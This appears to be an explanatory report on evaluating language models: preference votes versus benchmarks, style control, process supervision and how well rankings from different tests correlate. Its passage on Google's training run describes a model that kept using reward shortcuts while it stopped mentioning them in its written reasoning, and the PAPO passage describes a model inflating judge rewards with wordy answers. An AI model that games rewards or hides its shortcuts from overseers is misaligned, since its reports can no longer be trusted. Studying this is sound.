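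Clarity and formatting can also make an answer more helpful. A ten-year-old who asks why a bicycle slows down on gravel is better off with an explanation they can follow, and a numbered list may help someone repairing the brakes. Removing the effect of formatting from win rates therefore makes more sense for comparing what two models know about physics than for finding out which one helps people more. Researchers can publish both the raw and adjusted win rates to show how much the adjustment changes the result.

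Style control can also remove too little. It adjusts only for features that someone has counted, usually length and a few kinds of formatting. It would not adjust for an assertive tone, which made Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers less likely to notice errors, or for sarcasm, which took away almost all of a model's score in Feuer and colleagues' experiment. An adjusted win rate still includes the effects of tone, so it doesn't measure substance alone.

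### Rewriting both answers in one style

Researchers can change the answers instead of adjusting the votes. If a third model rewrites both answers in the same style without changing their claims, a judge has fewer differences in style to reward.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used this method to study self-preference, the tendency of judge models to favour their own answers. They described it with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the gap in quality between the two answers, δ, has an added bias term b:

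P(the judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b))

A judge that often picks its own answers might be biased, or its answers might be better. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of other strong models, which served as an estimate of true quality. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training picked its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the panel picked them. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in one lively style, the gap fell to 7.2 points, so over half of the apparent bias seems to have depended on style. The panel was only an approximate standard, since an earlier version of it matched human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

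Rewriting the answers accounts for differences in tone and wording, which a formula for length and headings leaves out. But the model that does the rewriting may correct an error, drop a qualification or make a clear explanation clumsy. Chen and colleagues checked that the meaning had changed very little. Even changes of layout can matter. Hwang and colleagues put all their research reports into one format to keep appearance from influencing the experts. The experts then consistently ranked the reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the judge model did, and the researchers suspect that their reformatting may have contributed.

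In the opening case, someone could rewrite the answers to the 100 prompts in one style and at similar lengths, then have GPT-4 compare the original pairs and the rewritten pairs. A large fall in the win rate would suggest that style or length had produced much of the original preference. If the rate stayed near 58%, the advantage would more likely lie in the answers' content or reasoning. But the test would need several hundred prompts, because 100 are too few to distinguish a 58% win rate from chance.

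## What does process supervision change in a model's answers?

Process supervision could lead a judge to prefer a model's answers for their content, because it trains the model on the steps of a solution, which a judge can read but a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. In several experiments, it made the written steps more accurate but barely changed the final answers. In others, it made answers longer, and a preference test alone can't show whether the judge rewarded accuracy or length. If GPT-4 still preferred the process-supervised model after someone had rewritten both sets of answers in the same style, the reason would probably be their content.

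### Imitating steps and rewarding them

The simpler method is fine-tuning on written steps. Researchers collect problems with worked solutions, then adjust the model so that each token of a solution becomes more likely given the tokens before it.

Most of the tokens in a worked solution belong to its steps. A model trained on those steps learns how to calculate, but also how the author words and lays out an explanation, so it may write differently even on prompts that need no calculation. The process-supervised model in the opening case seems to have been trained this way, since it learned from steps in its training text.

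The other method trains a second model, called a process reward model, to grade steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems, usually stopping at the first mistake. The reward model learned to predict these labels. To grade a new solution, it estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a program multiplies the estimates:

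score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step scores gives the estimated probability that the whole solution contains no mistake. A solution whose three steps get 0.95 each scores 0.86. If the steps get 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99, the one doubtful step lowers the score to 0.29. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer.

Researchers can use these scores to choose the best of many solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

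### Sounder solutions, hardly more correct answers

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on the written solutions. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer regardless of the steps, fine-tuned the model on these and repeated the cycle. The outcome-supervised model never saw the written solutions, apart from five worked examples in its first prompt.

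On the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its most common final answer was scored. The final-answer error was 22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision, a difference well within chance on 1,319 problems. People also checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model, and the trace error was 11.4% with process supervision and 19.8% with outcome supervision. Trace error covers only solutions with a correct final answer, so finding how many solutions were right throughout requires combining the two measures.

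| Out of 1,000 problems | Process supervision | Outcome supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 777 | 765 |
| Correct answer, at least one wrong step | about 89 | about 151 |
| Correct answer, every step right | about 688 | about 614 |

Process supervision gave only 12 more correct answers but about 75 more fully sound solutions. The models would score nearly the same on a benchmark that checks final answers, but a judge who read the steps carefully would have a reason to prefer the process-supervised model.

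The size of this advantage is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, the trace error is 4.8% for the process-supervised model and 7.9% for the other. If one rater's objection is enough, the figures are 18.0% and 31.7%. The ranges overlap, but the process-supervised model produces more sound solutions under either rule, by about 35 per 1,000 under the first and about 115 under the second. The gap between the average trace errors is about 2.3 standard errors, so the choice of 200 solutions probably doesn't explain it.

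One problem given to the outcome-supervised model asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer and the arithmetic are right, but the quoted statement is nonsense. Many judges would mark it down simply as bad writing, so it can be hard to separate soundness from writing quality even in a maths solution.

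Uesato and colleagues let a reward model choose 30% of the problems to leave unanswered. The final-answer error on the rest fell to about a fifth of its previous level for the process-supervised model and about a third for the outcome-supervised one. They suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the reasoning steps are more reliable, but they did not test this explanation.

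A model can also learn sound steps without anyone labelling them. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only on whether solutions reached the right answer. Its predictions matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. When they used such a model to supply the rewards instead of checking final answers directly, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside maths.

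### Checking the steps by machine

Because human raters are slow and disagree, some later studies use tasks whose steps a program can check. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess. They first fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters on 10,000 synthetic analyses of chess positions. Each analysis considers three moves in a fixed format that states what a move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win.

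The researchers then gave copies of each model different rewards. One copy earned rewards only for a correctly formatted answer and a good move. The other also earned rewards for claims that agreed with the rules of chess or with Stockfish, a strong chess program:

reward = format + move quality + Σₖ wₖrₖ

Here rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, such as captures or winning chances. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and the training program raises the weights of the claim types the model is currently doing worst on. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were as follows.

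| Training | Found the best move | Chose the move it had rated highest | Average error in winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31 points |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45 points |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% | 22 points |

The two copies trained with rewards were equally good at finding moves. But the copy trained with outcome rewards alone contradicted or failed to complete its own analysis in more than a quarter of the positions, which the model had rarely done after fine-tuning. The other model, a version of Llama, made these errors in 69% of positions with outcome rewards alone and 1.5% with step rewards. Training on outcomes can therefore undo some of what a model has learned by imitating good steps.

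These measures favour step rewards because the training rewarded the same things the researchers later measured. The error in winning chances also counts a missing estimate as an error of 100 points, so omissions may explain some of the increase under outcome rewards.

Three judge models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, provided a more independent comparison by rating the analyses from 1 to 5. To keep better moves from affecting the ratings, Kim and colleagues chose versions of Qwen3-8B that found the best move about equally often, 50.5% of the time when trained with step rewards and 50.7% when trained with outcome rewards alone.

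| Quality | With step rewards | Outcome rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.86 | 2.50 |
| Completeness | 3.24 | 2.30 |
| Clarity | 3.75 | 2.43 |
| Fluency | 3.83 | 3.10 |
| Overall | 3.42 | 2.58 |

A model can evidently earn much better ratings for what it writes without giving better final answers. This resembles the opening case, but it doesn't show that the judges were rewarding soundness. The outcome-only version had not been fine-tuned on formatted analyses, so the two versions also differed in format. The judges' instructions favoured analyses that considered several moves and gave concrete details such as win rates, which the fine-tuning had taught the other version to include. The gap in ratings was smallest for relevance, which depended most on whether the analysis considered good moves for the position.

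Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its final answers were right 76.3% of the time with step rewards and 76.0% without them. In the steps, 90.5% of the calculations were right with step rewards and 65.8% without. The final answer matched the conclusion of the steps 88.9% of the time with step rewards and 62.1% without, so the outcome-trained model often gave a final answer different from the number it had reached in its steps.

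### When step rewards make answers longer

Rewarding steps can also teach a model to write too many of them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Rewards for steps that matched a reference solution raised its accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards. In a closer look at 45 problems, the solutions of the model trained with step rewards differed in length from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for outcome rewards. Only 22% of them were logically valid, compared with 40% for outcome rewards.

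These figures come from the paper's results table, although its abstract reports higher validity for step rewards. The difference in validity is only about eight solutions on 45 problems, but it is in the opposite direction to Uesato and colleagues' result. Process supervision here produced more correct answers and apparently worse reasoning. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on outcome gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid solutions, both higher than with outcome rewards alone.

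A judge's bias toward long answers makes the problem worse when its grades are used as training rewards. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade the reasoning in each solution as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on these grades alone. Its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems first rose to 44.0%. Then its solutions grew much longer, because wordy ones earned higher grades, and accuracy eventually fell to 2.4% even as the rewards reached their maximum. The researchers avoided this collapse by rewarding correct final answers and comparing reasoning grades only among solutions with correct final answers. Accuracy then reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% when they rewarded only final answers.

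Kim and colleagues also tried training Qwen3-8B to write chess analyses using rewards from a judge model, GPT-4o mini. The resulting analyses often read like someone thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that the judge scored self-questioning as careful reasoning. GPT-4o later rated these analyses 2.2 overall, compared with 3.4 for those from the model whose claims Stockfish had checked. Rewards from a judge model can thus make another model's answers look careful without making their claims more accurate.

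If the process-supervised model in the opening case learned by imitation, no reward favoured longer answers. It may still have written fuller answers, because a model that has learned to show its working tends to do so in other answers too.

### Evidence of better final answers

Process supervision sometimes produces clearly better final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared ways of choosing among 100 solutions that one model wrote for each of 234 questions from recent science and maths exams. A process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. In a more controlled test, the paper trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of labels, and process supervision gave better results at every amount of training data.

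The OpenAI researchers think the amount of supervision explains why their result conflicts with that of Uesato and colleagues. They trained their process reward model on about 800,000 labelled steps, while Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000. This is plausible, but the experiments also measured different things. The OpenAI researchers tested how well a reward model could choose among many solutions, and they never used its grades to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing better among solutions would not help a chatbot that writes only one answer to each prompt.

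Other researchers trained the model that writes the answers and still found gains, including on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 55.0% when trained with Tan and colleagues' method, up from 47.0% with outcome rewards alone. The 3-billion-parameter version's score fell from 38.8% to 36.3%.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 responses to each prompt, then trained copies of it to prefer one response in a pair over the other. One copy learned from pairs chosen by the quality of their reasoning, which the researchers scored for confidence, relevance and coherence. Another learned from pairs with one right and one wrong final answer. The copy trained on reasoning quality scored higher on MMLU-Pro (48.7% versus 46.4%) and QASC (87.2% versus 84.2%).

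QASC is the closest of these tests to ARC-Challenge because it also uses school science questions. Process supervision can therefore change multiple-choice scores. But the researchers did not score whether individual steps were true, and the coherence score, which had the largest weight, came from a general reward model that rates text quality, so the gains may have come from something broader than sounder steps.

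### How often does a correct answer hide a bad step?

A final-answer score can fail to reflect a large gain in soundness only if many correct answers rest on bad steps, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 Amazon paper unrelated to the ByteDance study of the same name, reports flawed reasoning behind 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers, as judged by Claude. In one example, the task is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution begins by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which can't reveal anything useful because the sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine. It still gives the correct answer of two weighings.

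*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases as extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference. The two studies used different models, problems and checkers, and probably different standards for what counts as a flaw. The standard matters a great deal, because Uesato and colleagues' trace error rate was about four times as high when one rater's objection was enough to count an error as when both raters had to agree.

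Wang and colleagues found that models gave bad reasons for right answers much more often when picking the better of two responses than when solving maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34%. So a judge model in a preference test can pick the better answer without noticing what makes it better. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A model that reasons badly seldom reaches exactly the right number, but it picks the better of two responses about half the time. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, and some developers remove them from training data or rewrite them without options.

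The Amazon paper includes a formula that helps to estimate the effect on a test such as ARC-Challenge. Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer and that unsound reasoning gives it with probability ε. If a model reasons soundly on a share α of the questions, its accuracy is

α + ε(1 − α)

This is the earlier formula for guessing, with sound reasoning in place of knowledge. Suppose process supervision raises α from 0.70 to 0.75. If the answer is a number that nobody could guess, ε is close to 0 and accuracy rises by 5 points. With four options and random guessing, ε is 0.25 and accuracy rises by 3.75 points. If a model can usually rule out two wrong options, ε is 0.5 and accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Multiple choice therefore reduces the accuracy gained from sounder reasoning, but it can't turn that gain into a loss.

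### Where written reasoning helps

Better reasoning can raise a score only if the questions require reasoning, and the need for reasoning can vary widely within a single exam. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used the Law School Admission Test, which has multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. As a pilot, Ku trained a process reward model on 209 questions with official explanations to score how well a reasoning trace evaluated each option and gave the right reason. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters then wrote five responses to each question in a newer test.

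| Method | Logical reasoning (50 questions) | Reading comprehension (27 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 52% | 52% |
| Most common answer of five | 50% | 67% |
| Response with the best reasoning score | 62% | 67% |

Choosing by reasoning score answered six more questions correctly than choosing the most common answer in logical reasoning, but the two methods did equally well in reading comprehension. Choosing by reasoning score improved on the first response in both sections. Six questions are too few to be sure of the difference.

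A larger experiment in the same paper had similar results. Ku tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 older questions, with and without their reasoning phase. The reasoning phase raised Claude's score by 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. The contrast was weaker for GPT-5, which gained 3.8 and 2.7 points. Both models scored above 93% even without the reasoning phase, which left little room for improvement.

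Many ARC-Challenge questions need even less reasoning than these, and in the tests by Molfese and colleagues, written reasoning added only about 3 points. Making some of the written steps more accurate probably adds less, and a gain of 1 point would be hard to detect with 1,172 questions. Under letter-probability scoring, the model writes no steps, so better steps can't raise its score.

These reasons could explain why process supervision brought no gain on ARC-Challenge, but not why the process-supervised model scored 3.5 points lower.

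### When training changes the text more than the conduct

These studies all judged reasoning by what the models wrote, and training can change the writing without improving what a model does. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training had acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

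Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training no longer acted on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

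Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model was behaving better. Process supervision carries less of this risk when a program checks the steps. Kim and colleagues' program gave no reward for a missing claim, so the model could not gain by leaving out awkward ones. The risk is greater when the person or model grading the steps can't check them and has to judge them by how they read. GPT-4 was in a similar position in the opening case if it had no reference answers.

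### How much of a preference win could soundness explain?

Uesato and colleagues did not run a preference test, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what one would show. Suppose a judge always prefers a fully sound solution to a flawed one and chooses at random when both are sound or both are flawed. If the process-supervised model gives sound solutions to a share s₁ of the prompts and its rival to a share s₂, its win rate is

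1/2 + (s₁ − s₂)/2

With 68.8% of one model's answers sound and 61.4% of the other's, the win rate is 53.7%. If the judge instead declares a tie when both answers are sound or both are flawed, and the researchers leave out ties, the win rate is about 58%, provided the two models make their mistakes independently. By this estimate, sounder steps could account for all of the 8.2 percentage points by which the win rate in the opening case exceeds 50%, or for less than half of them, depending on how GPT-4 treated those pairs.

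This estimate is generous because it assumes that the judge never misses a bad step and that every prompt involves steps that can go wrong, which a request for a birthday poem does not. Longer answers could also produce a 58% win rate with no gain in soundness, if GPT-4's judgments favored length as much as those of Arena's voters did and the difference in length was large enough. The win rate may therefore reflect sounder steps, longer answers or both, and the two are hard to separate because a model that has learned to show its working usually writes more.

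## How closely do the two kinds of test agree when the same models take both?

Benchmark scores and preference results usually rank models in much the same order when the models differ greatly in ability. The rankings agree less when the models are similar in ability, and further training can raise a model's result on one kind of test while lowering it on the other.

Researchers measure this agreement with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the results match perfectly, at 0 they have no relation, and below 0 a model that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other. An ordinary correlation uses the scores themselves, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of r also implies how often the two tests pick the same winner from a random pair of models:

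share of pairs with the same winner = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.9, the same model wins on both tests in 86% of pairs. At 0.7, which many researchers would call a strong correlation, that falls to 75%, so the tests have different winners in a quarter of all pairs.

### Four sizes of one model

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found strong agreement. They tested four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared these models' answers with GPT-3.5's in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, rating each pair on a seven-point scale. The four models also took 160 benchmarks, a count that treats each subject within a benchmark, and each way of scoring it, as separate.

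Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and ARC had one of the highest average correlations. But ratings for safety and for resisting hostile prompts went down as most benchmark scores went up, and ratings for help with language had no clear relation to the scores.

The thousands of dialogues make each model's rating precise, but every correlation still rests on four points, one per model. With n models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if

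r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

exceeds a critical value, which is 4.30 for four models. That requires a correlation above 0.95. If two tests were unrelated and their scores followed bell curves, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four models, so one in ten would exceed 0.8 by luck. A rank correlation could not be significant at all. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal happens by chance 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time.

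The models also differed mainly in size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so if scores on two tests both rise with model size, they will correlate even if the tests measure different things. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the full table of correlations between the 160 benchmarks and 55 categories of human rating. They found only three nonzero singular values, which means that three independent patterns are enough to reproduce the table, and suggested that three underlying dimensions of performance explain it. But with only four models there can be no more than three patterns, and random numbers would have given three too. This is because calculating a correlation starts by subtracting each test's average, after which the four models' scores on that test add up to zero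 and any three of them determine the fourth.

They then predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. The study is reasonable evidence that benchmarks and people both favour the larger models in a family, but it can't show whether they would agree about two models of the same size.

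### Leading models from different developers

Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight top models on four tests. LiveBench and Stanford's HELM benchmark collection score answers against a key. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto uses a judge model.

| Tests | Kinds of test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Both have an answer key | 0.94 |
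| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | Both use preferences | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | One of each | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | One of each | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | One of each | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | One of each | 0.40 |

With eight models, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant. Both pairs of similar tests have correlations above that threshold, and none of the mixed pairs do. The mixed pairs may still be related, since a measured correlation of 0.65 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

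Models mostly write their answers in LiveBench, as they do in the preference tests, so the need to write an answer instead of picking one can't explain much of the low agreement between them. LiveBench's 18 tasks include writing code, solving logic puzzles, correcting typos and putting the sentences of film plots in order, and a program checks the results (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024). The main difference from a preference test is that LiveBench gives no credit for a clear or friendly answer.

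Tests of the same kind can also disagree. Among the 15 best models in White and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o1-mini came first in reasoning and twelfth in language. Preference tests also disagree with each other. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a judge model ranked many models by comparing each with one fixed opponent. Agreement with Arena's ranking varied with the opponent, but on average the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. By the formula above, HELM's correlation of 0.68 with Arena implies almost exactly the same share, although the two studies covered different models.

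Agreement also depends on whether a benchmark covers what the voters ask about. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models by votes on their Basque answers. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, and the correlation was especially strong for benchmarks written in Basque instead of translated from English. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average, and some Spanish and English benchmarks had large negative correlations, because models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in other languages.

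An overall correlation can hide differences between skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divided benchmark results into eight skills and compared them with Arena ratings for 13 models. The average of the eight skills correlated positively with the ratings, as did general language understanding and knowledge of particular fields. A skill that combined strict logical inference with avoiding bias correlated negatively. The paper suggests that models with this skill give cautious answers, which voters find less helpful.

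Votes may be a poor guide to specialised work. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well models predict the effects of changes at companies. The model ranked higher on Arena was the better predictor of real changes in 60% of 55 pairs, while the more expensive model was better in 67% of pairs. Many of the models had nearly equal prediction scores, so neither figure is precise.

### Why similar models produce weaker agreement

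Two tests can agree less when the models being compared have closer ratings, even if the relationship between the tests stays the same. Suppose a judge's preference for long answers moves ratings up or down by about 30 points. This hardly affects the ranking of models whose ratings differ by hundreds of points, but it can change the order of models only 20 points apart.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If r is the correlation in a varied group of models, and u is the standard deviation of ability in a narrower group divided by that in the varied group, the correlation in the narrower group is

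r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With a correlation of 0.9 and a spread that shrinks to 30%, this gives 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.0729), or about 0.53.

| Remaining spread of ability | Correlation | Pairs with the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level of ability, which real tests only approximate. Still, the table shows why a high correlation across a whole leaderboard isn't enough to determine which of two neighbouring models people will prefer.

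Chance errors lower a correlation too, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman published the formula for it in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose chance typically moves each model's score by 1 point. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 10² / (10² + 1²), or 0.99. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is only 0.5, and the test would have a correlation of about 0.71 with an error-free test that measured exactly the same quality. More questions and more votes reduce attenuation, but they don't make the models differ more.

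A benchmark that has become too easy narrows the range of scores further. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by a single answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that every benchmark it could analyse question by question gave the least information about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark whose models had similar abilities, the correlation between accuracy and estimated ability was only 0.21.

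### Ten versions of the same base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison, used models that all started as copies of the same NVIDIA base model with 30 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. Ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, had up to six days to train one copy each into a useful assistant. The agents chose their own data and methods.

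The researchers tested the finished models on 20 benchmarks, 16 of ability and four of safety. They also ran a blind vote at a conference and online, in which visitors wrote most of the questions. The ratings came from 795 votes that passed checks, such as whether the voter had taken enough time to read both answers.

To combine the benchmarks, the researchers compared each model with the untrained base model and with NVIDIA's own chat version:

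progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA chat version's score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, for example, the base model scored 14.6%, the NVIDIA chat version 66.0% and the Astra-trained model 46.0%, so the Astra-trained model made 61% of the progress from the base model's score to the chat version's. A model's overall progress was its median progress over 12 of the benchmarks.

Progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Both are above the 0.65 needed for significance with ten models, but the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. In nine of the 45 pairs, the model with more progress had the lower rating without style control. The correlations for single benchmarks varied much more. In this table, the values for MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA can be calculated from the published scores and ratings.

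| Benchmark | Type | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers graded by a judge model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers compared by a judge model | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice in many subjects | 0.26 |
| SuperGPQA | Multiple choice in many subjects | 0.24 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition maths | −0.30 |

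Judge models predicted people's votes best, as one might expect, since they also assessed whole answers to open requests. Among the multiple-choice benchmarks, only GPQA Diamond seemed to agree well with them, and much of that agreement may be an artifact of formatting.

GPQA Diamond required a last line such as "Answer: C". The Step-trained model left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. The Muse-trained model left it out of 1,335, often because it had not finished reasoning, and scored 10.3%. People also gave both models low ratings, so these low scores raised the correlation. When the line was included, the Step-trained model was right about 45% of the time and the Muse-trained model about 65%. If those figures replaced their official scores, the correlation would fall from 0.77 to below 0.25. This probably corrects too much, because the Muse-trained model may have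 finished mainly the easier questions. However, that model also had the highest score on MMLU-Pro.

Problems of this kind can even cause two runs of the same benchmark to rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings of models with HELM's on the same benchmarks. On ten of them, the average rank correlation was 0.74. On four that required the model to write an exact label, it was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included examples and the paper's prompts did not.

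### Long reasoning and short answers

The Muse-trained model solved 66.7% of the AIME 2026 problems, while no other agent's model solved more than 20%, but it placed eighth of ten in the style-controlled human ratings. Its agent had trained it on long reasoning traces, which helped with competition maths. In the human vote, the site hid the reasoning and limited the length of each response. The model reached the limit before answering in 8.6% of cases, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Many of its other answers were short.

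Voters chose the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes where the two answers differed in length. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens, or a sentence or two. It had improved as much on the benchmarks as the Gemini-trained model, whose style-controlled rating was 94 points higher.

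Style control did not remove the relationship between length and rating. The rank correlation between a model's median answer length and its rating fell from 0.78 to 0.72 after the adjustment. Longer answers may have been more complete, which would be a good reason to prefer them. Formatting seemed to matter more than it had on Arena in 2024. An answer with one standard deviation more list items than its opponent had about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, compared with less than 51% by Arena's estimate. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 795 votes.

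Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test measure different things, because most benchmarks check one skill in a fixed format, while people judge a whole answer to their own question. The results fit this view, but some of the disagreement arose because models failed to follow a format or because answer length was limited, and that part is little evidence of either the models' skill or people's preferences.

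### When the agents trained on the votes

In a second stage, each agent received the questions, answers and votes from its own model's contests and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers then repeated the benchmarks and held a new vote. Because both votes included NVIDIA's chat version, the researchers could measure how much each model's standing had changed relative to it.

With style control, eight of the ten models moved closer to the NVIDIA version, by up to 172 points. Benchmark results hardly changed; the median gain was 2 points of progress. The rank correlation between the models' changes in rating and their changes in progress was −0.19.

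The DeepSeek-trained model gained those 172 points as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, but it made only 4 points more progress on the benchmarks. But the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the Astra-trained model kept its place although its median answer shrank from 519 to 305 tokens.

The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18. Its GPQA Diamond score dropped from 48.3% to 4.7% after the second stage, as the number of answers missing the required last line rose from 80 to 1,435. Among the answers that included the line, accuracy went from about 51% to 50%. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by nearly 2 points. The model's science knowledge seems to have stayed about the same, but it seems to have stopped giving its choices in the format the scoring program required.

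With only ten models, the correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so improvements on the two kinds of test may still be related. Judging by the published margins of error, noise also accounts for about a third of the variation in the rating changes. Each agent trained only one model at each stage, so another run could have produced different results.

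After the second stage, the correlation between the models' total progress and their style-controlled ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30. Range restriction probably explains part of this fall. The standard deviation of the ratings shrank from about 60 points to 38, mainly because the weakest models caught up. By the formula, that alone would lower a correlation of 0.72 to about 0.55. The rest could be chance, or training on votes may have taught the models things that the benchmarks don't test.

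### One model before and after training

Earlier studies compared a model with a further-trained version of itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning it on answers that people had written and then applying RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

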